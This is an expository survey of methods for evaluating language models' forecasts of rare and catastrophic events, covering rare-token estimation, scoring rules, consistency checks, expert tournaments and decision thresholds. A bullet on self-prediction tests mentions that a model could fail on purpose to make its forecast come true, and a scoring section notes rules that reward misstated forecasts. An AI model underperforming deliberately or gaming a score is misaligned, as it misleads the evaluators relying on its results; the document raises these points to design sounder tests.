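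Researchers used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often a language model produced particular rare tokens. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few to see most of these events even once. One method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the token. Another split each of the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them to turn 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

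Importance sampling was more accurate, but it fails when inputs that produce the event are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, applies adaptive splitting to the activations. Each round, the method scores 2,000 activations by how far the target token is from being the top choice, keeps the best 40%, and copies them. It then moves the copies at random, using a distribution fitted to real activations to keep them plausible. Keeping 40% each round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination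 but more scattered.

Some of these activations may not correspond to any real input. The "true" values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. The tests used the same small models and single tokens, so they don't show how well the method works on long answers from current models.

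Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead studied how risk grows with the number of prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a given behaviour, and the largest of these probabilities tends to rise with the number of prompts. They found that the logarithm of this largest probability roughly follows a power law. For example, if the largest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the largest probability will be about 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻³·⁴ among 100,000.

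Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and extrapolated it to as many as 90,000. In their main test, 72% of the forecasts of the largest probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a behaviour is likely to appear at all, but too rough to serve as the true value in a calibration test. Jones and colleagues also drew both samples from the same source, so the results don't cover cases where users start asking different kinds of questions.

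Other methods need fewer samples to estimate one prompt's failure rate. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) reports that the importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Pernice and Aranguri's own extrapolation method needed up to 30 times fewer. But the 30-fold figure is based on how well the method separated prompts that ever produced a failure from those that did not, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate.

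### Asking a model how often it will fail

An evaluator can turn these methods, which measure a model's failure rate, into a calibration test by first asking the model to predict that rate. Suppose the model has to add up the amounts on an invoice, and a program generates a new invoice for each attempt and checks the answer. The evaluator shows the model how the program generates invoices, the exact prompt and settings, and what counts as a failure, then asks what share of attempts will fail.

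A forecast failure rate of one in 10,000 implies ten failures in 100,000 attempts. If the model fails 80 times, the calibration ratio is 8, with a 95% interval of 6.3 to 10. The evaluator can repeat this on thirty tasks with different failure rates, for example by varying the length of the invoices or the number of currencies. Most experiments on self-prediction have used tasks that models often fail, so they don't show whether a model can distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

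Several details matter more when failures are rare:

- Each attempt needs a new input. A thousand attempts at each of 100 invoices provide much less information about invoices in general than 100,000 different invoices.
- If the checking program wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, the measured rate can't fall much below 0.1%. People should review every recorded failure and a sample of the successes.
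- The attempts should take place in separate conversations that don't mention the forecast, because a model could make its forecast come true by failing on purpose.
- A second model should predict the same rates. If it does equally well, the first model's forecasts may reflect general knowledge about the task rather than knowledge of itself.

### Puzzles with computable odds

For some questions, an evaluator can calculate the true probability exactly. Suppose a plant has four pumps, each of which breaks down independently in 1% of months, and a flood disables all four in one month out of 10,000. The probability of losing all four in a month is

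0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0001.

A model that answers one in 100 million has multiplied the four breakdown rates correctly but left out the flood. If the only clue in the puzzle is that the plant is beside a river, the model has to identify flooding as a risk and estimate its probability, which takes judgement.

An evaluator can measure errors of judgement and errors of arithmetic separately by asking for the model's inputs as well as its answer. Suppose the true probability is one in 10,000. The model estimates one input, the probability of a flood, at one in 50,000 but states a total of one in a million. A program that combines all the model's inputs gets about one in 50,000. The model's judgement is therefore too low by a factor of 5 and its arithmetic by a further factor of 20, which makes its answer 100 times too low. The arithmetic check needs no outcome, so it also works on real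 questions about wars or pandemics.

Other puzzles can test how a model updates on evidence. If one shipment in 10,000 contains a dangerous item, and a scanner flags 99% of dangerous shipments and 1% of safe ones, a flagged shipment has just under a 1% chance of being dangerous. A second independent flag raises this to about 50%. Each test should use new numbers so that the model can't recall the answer from a textbook.

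An epidemic simulation in *ForecastBench-Sim* came close to this design. The models received a report giving the infection rate, the average length of an infection and the number of people infected so far. Only 7 of the 24 models forecast the number of new infections better than a standard set of epidemic equations using the same report, so the report contained enough information for better forecasts. The models used little or no reasoning in most cases, so an evaluator should repeat such a test with more reasoning and a tool for running code. If the error disappears, it was probably a calculation error.

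### Scoring the ratio

Errors in tiny probabilities barely affect the Brier score, so it is better to grade these estimates by the ratio of the true probability to the stated one.

Let *p* be the true probability and *q* the stated one. A general form of proper loss is

loss = ∫ₚ^*q* (*t* − *p*) *w*(*t*) d*t*,

where *w*(*t*) is a positive weight. The slope of the loss is (*q* − *p*)*w*(*q*), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at *q* = *p*. A constant weight gives a multiple of the Brier penalty. Substituting *t* = *pu* gives

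loss = *p*² ∫₁^(*q*/*p*) (*u* − 1) *w*(*pu*) d*u*.

For the loss to depend only on *q*/*p*, the weight has to cancel *p*², so *w*(*t*) = 1/*t*². The integral is then

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

This is the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used to compare their methods. For a true probability of one in a million, the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. Both values are the same for a true probability of one in a billion. The logarithmic score has the opposite asymmetry for rare events, with expected penalties of about 6.7*p* for a tenfold overestimate and 1.4*p* for a tenfold underestimate.

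A version for real outcomes replaces *p* with the outcome *y* (1 or 0) and drops the terms that don't depend on the forecast:

score = *y*/*q* + ln *q*.

This score, for which lower is better, is proper but extremely noisy when calculated from only a few real events. If a model's forecast is one in a million, the score is −13.8 when nothing happens and about a million when the event does. The standard deviation is about 1,000 even if the forecast is correct, while a tenfold overestimate raises the expected score by only 1.4. In a mixed set, this question adds as much variance as about 10,000 questions at 1%. Averaging over 100 million runs of a simulation would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, but real events can't be repeated that many times.

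### A loss that can handle zero

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite if a model assigns an event zero probability. The shifted-power loss in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids this with the weight *w*(*t*) = (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*), where *ε* is a tiny constant. With *α* = 2 and *ε* = 10⁻⁹, assigning zero probability to a one-in-a-million event gives a loss of about 990, while the losses for tenfold errors barely change.

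The other parameter, *α*, controls whether underestimates get a larger loss than overestimates. The table leaves out the small effect of *ε* and multiplies each loss by *p*^(*α* − 2), as the paper does, so that the scaled loss is the same for every true probability.

| *α* | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 (close to the logarithmic score) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
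| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

The choice of *α* can change which method ranks higher. With *α* = 1.5, adaptive splitting did better than recombination on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. With *α* = 2, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

The multiplier *p*^(*α* − 2) can reward a model for misstating its forecast. The paper shows that the true probability always gets the best score, but a forecaster is usually unsure what that probability is. Suppose a model thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. Its honest forecast is the average, about one in 20,000, but it would get the best expected score by stating one in 100,000 if *α* = 1.5, or about one in 10,000 if *α* = 3. Only *α* = 2 rewards the honest average, because the multiplier is then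 always 1. An evaluator who wants another value of *α* can avoid this problem by setting the multiplier for each group of questions in advance, without using the true probabilities.

### From closed worlds to open ones

Failures in simulations can carry over to real data. For example, *ForecastBench-Sim* reports that models set the upper percentiles of their long-range forecasts too low, both in Freeciv and on historical measles records. There is less evidence that success carries over. Models' combined scores on *ForecastBench-Sim* had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their results on FutureEval, 0.86 with Prophet Arena (which uses live market questions) and 0.37 with ForecastBench. But capable models tend to do well on many tests. After adjustment for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25 respectively, and all three 95% intervals included zero. None of these comparisons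 isolates rare events.

Skill with rare events may not carry over from one game to another. The published rankings of the 24 models on the Micropolis and Freeciv rare-event questions correlate at only about 0.35. Within Freeciv, models that ranked higher on rare events tended to rank lower on ordinary ones (a correlation of −0.70), largely because some models gave low probabilities to everything.

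Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but suggests that the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts could be similar in both. The same might be true of the gap between common and rare events. But before a real catastrophe, the forecaster may have to think of the cause, and nobody can supply a complete list of causes to check against. These tests leave out that important difficulty, because a model asked about a plane crash in Micropolis learns from the question that planes can crash, and the pump puzzle mentions the flood.

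A simulation can test part of this ability. The evaluator could add a cause of disaster that neither the report nor the questions mention, then ask the model for the probability that the city loses half its population for any reason. The model might list causes whose probabilities add up to 0.2% and give an overall probability of 0.3%. If the measured rate is 1%, the model has left some room for unlisted causes, but not enough. This test is still limited to hidden causes that the designer can think of.

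## Judging forecasts that will not resolve in time

Evaluators cannot score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in the usual way. No one would be alive to score it if extinction happened, and survival could be confirmed only more than 70 years from now. Even then, survival would be weak evidence about which forecast was better, because it is only 1% more likely under a forecast of 0.01% than under a forecast of 1%. Evaluators have to look for other evidence, such as contradictions between the model's answers, its record on questions that resolve sooner, and the views of other forecasters.

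### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose an evaluator asks a model six questions in separate conversations.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.6% |
| Extinction between 2050 and 2100, if humanity survives until 2050 | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, mainly because of AI | 0.7% |
| Extinction by 2100, mainly because of a pandemic | 0.5% |
| Extinction by 2100, mainly for any other reason | 0.2% |

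The three causes cover every case without overlapping, so their probabilities should add up to the first answer, but they add up to 1.4%. The answers for the two periods imply a probability of 0.6% + 99.4% × 2%, or about 2.6%. The model's answers therefore imply three different values for the same probability, and at least two of them are wrong.

A contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. Since 1% and 2.6% differ by a factor of 2.6, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of at least √2.6, or about 1.6, whatever the true probability is. If two answers to the same question were 0.01% and 1%, at least one would be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

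*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three kinds of check. Rewording a question should not change the answer, an event should never be less likely than a narrower event it contains, and probabilities that must add up to a fixed total should do so. The 2050 and 2100 forecasts pass the second check, since 0.6% is below 1%, and only the third reveals the problem with them.

### Measuring a contradiction by betting on it

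*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) measures a model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. If the prices of these bets stayed fixed, the trader could raise the stakes without limit and make unlimited profit from any contradiction. The paper therefore uses a market in which each trade moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from *a* to *p* earns ln *p* − ln *a* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) if it doesn't.

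If the model answers *a* and *b* to two versions of the same question, the trader moves both prices to *p* and earns

The value is 2 ln *p* − ln *a* − ln *b* if the event happens and 2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) − ln(1 − *b*) if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is highest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

profit = −2 ln[√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))].

A set of answers fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01, which is the profit from answers of 50% and 60%. For small probabilities *a* and *b*, the profit is close to (√*a* − √*b*)², so this limit is far too lenient.

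| Two answers to one question | Ratio | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 1.2 | 0.010 |
| 1% and 2.6% | 2.6 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 10 | 0.005 |
| 0.01% and 1% | 100 | 0.008 |

A model could contradict itself by a factor of 100 and still pass the consistency check. Paleka and colleagues also offer a measure based on standard deviations, but the same contradiction would pass under their limit. For rare events, an evaluator should report the ratio between the conflicting answers and set a limit on that ratio, such as two.

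### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of check on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
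|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the first row correlated well with accuracy on both sets, but the negation check's correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

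Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with the prices the trader would have moved them to. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 more recent models on the next day's share returns. They asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, one at a time, and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. One model gave 40% to one range of returns, 38.3% to the range next to it and 81.7% to the two combined. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the least coherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent one, while Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216. A large difference in coherence may therefore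 mean only a small difference in accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar's method also works on questions that nobody can score yet. For returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, incoherence was three to four times as high as in the most coherent model's next-day forecasts. Incoherence rose when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one prompt. Most users will ask only one of a set of linked questions, so an evaluator should ask each one in a separate conversation.

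*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more positive, describing most models' logical consistency as reliable and largely mature. It examined whether models understood structures such as nested or mutually exclusive markets, which is easier than giving 14 separate answers that agree exactly.

### Consistent and wrong by a factor of 100

When shown the contradiction, the model in the extinction example might revise its forecasts to 0.6% by 2050, 2% for the following fifty years and 2.6% overall. These forecasts are consistent with each other, but so are 0.006%, 0.02% and 0.026%, which are a hundred times smaller.

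Any consistent set of forecasts can be converted into another consistent set in which every catastrophe is 100 times less likely. The new set is a weighted average that gives 1% weight to the original forecasts and 99% to certainty that no catastrophe will happen. It is consistent because a weighted average of two consistent sets always is. At least one of the original and new sets must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but no consistency check can show which. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster, one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

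A large contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecast of extinction, but finding no contradictions is only a weak reason to trust it.

### What the existential risk tournament found

Another approach is to trust the long-run forecasts of whoever does best on questions that resolve sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this idea on people. It ran from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had an incentive to persuade one another.

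By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
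| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI improved. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

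Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

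Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks such as extinction.

A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If luck caused two-thirds of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14, which is within the margin of error of about 0.15 for 169 people. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

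Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because people may forecast the distant future differently than the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. Language models might also change their approach when a question's answer cannot be checked.

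Short-run accuracy is more useful for ruling forecasters out. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If a language model did as badly on resolved questions, there would be no reason to trust its forecasts about extinction.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams, asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other team, and pays more for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, each person's best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

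Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on ten questions about events a few weeks away, such as covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them only by lottery. The table gives the median error of each group's central forecasts on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

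| Prizes for | Median standardised error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 |

Forecasters who tried to match the panel did as well as those who aimed for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group with accuracy prizes did slightly better. The superforecasters had plenty of data and long experience of feedback on these questions, but nobody has either for questions about extinction.

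The main objection is that the method rewards errors that everyone shares. In the mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring, each forecaster receives an independent signal that is correct on average. Suppose instead that forecaster *i* reports

*θ* + *c* + *eᵢ*,

where *θ* is the truth, *c* is an error common to everyone and *eᵢ* is an individual error. The median of a large team is then close to *θ* + *c*. With a penalty equal to the squared distance from that median, a forecaster who repeats the shared error pays almost nothing, while one who reports the truth pays *c*². If everyone underestimates a risk a hundredfold, *c* is −2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the only accurate forecaster pays a penalty of 4.

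Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong track records have little reason to expect bias from one another. This is reasonable for next month's oil price but less convincing for extinction, because the tournament found no link between track records and long-run estimates. Karger and colleagues also discuss a forecaster who has read an important article that the other team may have missed. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that none does is only 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the information. But 50 copies of one language model have the same training, so if the first copy's forecast doesn't reflect the article, the other 49 forecasts probably don't either.

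Copies of a model could also predict one another's answers accurately without any insight into the question. The panel should at least include people and models from different developers, though those models may still have learned from many of the same texts.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, regard such scores as imperfect proxies and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help predict objective outcomes. They recommend pairing each long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters learn within days how well they understand other people's views, though not whether those views are right.

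### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to reward honest answers even when they are unpopular. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a higher score:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the respondents' predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

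Suppose respondents say whether the yearly risk of a pandemic that kills 100 million people is above 1%. On average they predict that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will usually predict a larger share of yes answers than other people do, and so expects the actual share to exceed the average prediction.

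A well-informed minority can therefore score well, which is an advantage over matching the median. But the score measures only opinions. If a mistaken article persuades 30% of respondents that the risk is high, and few people realise how many have read it, their answer also scores 0.69.

A cash prize also doesn't work as an incentive for a language model. A developer could instead use either score as a training reward, but rewarding a model for matching a panel would teach it the panel's errors along with the panel's knowledge.

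### Comparing a model with an expert panel

An evaluator can also compare a model's forecast with estimates from people who know the subject. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and screening became mandatory for synthetic DNA and RNA orders.

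The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the researchers' test showed that models already had. This was the only part of the forecast that anyone could check quickly. The higher estimate of 1.5% also assumed other capabilities, so this result doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5%. But a language model that gave the panel's 0.3% would be matching an estimate based partly on an outdated view of AI.

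If one consistent forecaster had given both of the experts' medians for the same year, that forecaster could have assigned at most a 20% probability to all the capabilities arriving, because 20% × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. An evaluator can ask a language model for that probability too, to see whether the model disagrees with the panel about AI progress or about biology.

Some researchers have used language models to simulate experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI would increase the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Their calculation combines the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. For one kind, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they collected estimates from nine human experts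 and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts.

The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so if those for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be about 1/37 of the correct figure.

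The human experts disagreed more about these quantities as the assumed AI became more capable. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high capability levels, where there is the least evidence. Murray and colleagues note that the simulated experts' agreement could reflect a lack of diversity among the personas. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, five personas whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide as much information as 1.2 independent experts. An evaluator who treated them as five independent experts would report far too narrow a range.

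The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent. Some estimates of AI's effect fell when the AI could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that it could still solve all the easier ones. The human panel's estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate was a third of the risk without AI, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline, and some experts' stated uncertainty had little relation to how far their estimates were from the group's average. When a model and a panel disagree, either could be wrong, and their written reasons are often more useful than the size of the gap.

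### Breaking the question into nearer ones

A forecast for 2100 becomes partly testable if it depends on something that will happen, or fail to happen, much sooner. Let *U* be extinction by 2100 and *C* a warning event by 2030. Then

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + [1 − P(*C*)] × P(*U* given not *C*).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to extinction, 10% to the warning event, and 6% to extinction if the warning event happens. Its probability of extinction without the warning event must then be about 0.44%. If it gives 2% when asked for that probability directly, its forecasts are inconsistent. In 2030, the evaluator will learn whether the warning event happened. The evaluator can then give the model this information and check whether its estimate of extinction moves to about 6% if the event happened, or 0.44% if it didn't, as its earlier forecasts imply.

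In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such events. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which developments would most change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each development and how much it would change their view of the risk. A question's value depends on both, because an event that would change their view a lot is of little use if it almost certainly won't happen.

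Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict many people's rights or property by 2030, for example by stopping 5% of a country's adults from voting. But this question had only 3.6% of the maximum possible value, and the best question overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050, had 6.3%, so the answers would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction in place. The rankings also came from only eight people, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and measured what would change their minds, which may not be what best predicts extinction.

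Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as statements about causes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes mask mandates save lives but predicts more deaths if a government imposes one, because governments are more likely to do so in a severe epidemic. Similarly, a model might forecast a higher risk of catastrophe if governments adopt strict safeguards, because they would probably do so after a frightening incident. The evaluator can instead ask what would happen if governments adopted the safeguards today, with everything else unchanged. This gives a clearer estimate of the safeguards' effect, but the estimate cannot be scored against a real outcome, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without them.

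Some evidence suggests that language models handle conditional probabilities poorly. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' estimates as coarse and biased towards common numbers. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the conditional check on 41% of the sets built from platform questions and 66% of those built from news questions. These results don't show how accurate current models' conditional forecasts are.

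An evaluator can measure that directly but needs many questions, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If each condition has a 10% chance, about 100 of every 1,000 questions can be scored. The severity ladder for armed conflict is a practical source of such questions, because each of its 51 months with at least ten deaths tested the model's forecast of whether the toll would go on to reach a hundred. The final step to extinction remains untested, as does the top of that ladder.

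## Deciding how far the result can guide a high-stakes decision

A safeguard costs 20 units and prevents a loss of 10,000 units. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A language model forecasts a probability of 0.1%, which is too low to justify the safeguard. But in the 400-question record, events happened 2.25 times as often as the model forecast, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 4.27 for this calibration ratio.

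| Calibration ratio | Corrected probability | Expected loss prevented | Average gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 (lower limit) | 0.10% | 10.3 | −9.7 |
| 2.25 (best estimate) | 0.23% | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| 4.27 (upper limit) | 0.43% | 42.7 | +22.7 |

The corrected probability could be above or below the threshold. Allowing for shared causes among the questions, with a correlation of 0.1, widens the range to 0.07%–0.68%.

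The correction also assumes the model's error is the same at 0.1% as at 1%. We can't test this with the record, because every forecast in it was 1%. A recalibration slope of 0.8 instead of 1 would raise the best estimate to 0.36%, and a slope of 1.2 would lower it to 0.14%.

### When the threshold lies inside the interval

A buyer who cares only about averages can still decide, because the choice depends on the mean of the corrected probability, not its full range. With a gamma prior of shape 1 and rate 1, the mean calibration ratio is 2.0, which makes the mean corrected probability 0.20%, exactly the break-even point.

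Under the same prior, learning the true ratio exactly would be worth 2.5 units on average, an eighth of the safeguard's price. Testing to collect more data is therefore not worth more than 2.5 units for one decision, though a hundred similar decisions could justify spending 250.

The number of questions needed depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. If the true ratio were 4, a new test would need about 200 independent questions at 1% for its interval to exclude the break-even ratio of 2, assuming events happened at the expected rate. If the true ratio were 2.25, it would need about 12,000. But at 2.25, wrongly leaving out the safeguard increases the average loss by only 2.5 units, compared with 20 at a ratio of 4.

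A cautious default makes sense when the buyer could not recover from the loss. Someone who counts the loss as twice its face value would buy the safeguard if the probability of loss were above 0.1%. The whole range from 0.10% to 0.43% is above that threshold, though the low end is only just above it. The buyer should set this weight before seeing the forecast, since a large enough weight can justify any safeguard.

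The buyer can also look for a choice that doesn't depend on the exact probability. A smaller safeguard that costs 3 units and prevents half the loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is below even the wider range. Other choices need only a ranking. If a budget covers ten sites out of a hundred, the buyer needs to know which ten are most at risk. Khaitan and colleagues make a similar point about their conjectures, for which the model's ranking was more useful than its probabilities.

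### The dispute over heavy-tailed losses

All these calculations treat the loss as a fixed 10,000 units, but wars and pandemics vary enormously in size. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that the probability of such an event is a poor guide to the harm it will do. For example, a trader who thinks a market will probably rise may still bet on a fall, because a fall would be much larger than a rise.

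Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from events above a threshold *K* into two parts:

expected loss = *K* × P(loss > *K*) + ∫ P(loss > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

The expected loss from outcomes above a threshold is the threshold times the probability of exceeding it, plus the expected excess, counted as zero when the loss is below the threshold. A yes-or-no forecast of whether the loss will exceed the threshold covers only the first part. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the second part adds just 9% at a threshold that one outcome in 1,000 exceeds. But for many heavy-tailed losses, the probability of exceeding *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), where *α* is called the tail index, and the total is *α*/(*α* − 1) times the first part. At *α* = 1.16, the value at which 20% of people would own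 80% of the land, the total is about seven times the first part.

This can change the decision about the safeguard. If 10,000 is the smallest loss that counts and *α* is 1.16, the average loss is 72,500. A safeguard that prevents the whole loss is then worth buying if the probability of such a loss is above 0.028%, so the model's forecast of 0.1% justifies buying it even without correction.

If *α* is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put both pandemics and wars in this group. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, but their average can still be very large. For events that kill at least 10,000 people, with tolls capped at 8 billion, the average is about 15 times that minimum if *α* is 1 and about 1,800 times if *α* is 0.5.

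Taleb considers calibration an academic exercise except for bets with fixed payoffs. In 2007, for example, Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a property "collapse" with a position that gained from a mild decline but lost heavily from a severe one. Taleb (2020) adds that poor data strengthen the case for precaution, just as a passenger unsure of the pilot's skill should get off the plane.

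In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that forecasting tournaments were never meant to estimate the tails of distributions. Their programme aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon and had roughly a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. On more than 400 such questions, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and comparison groups.

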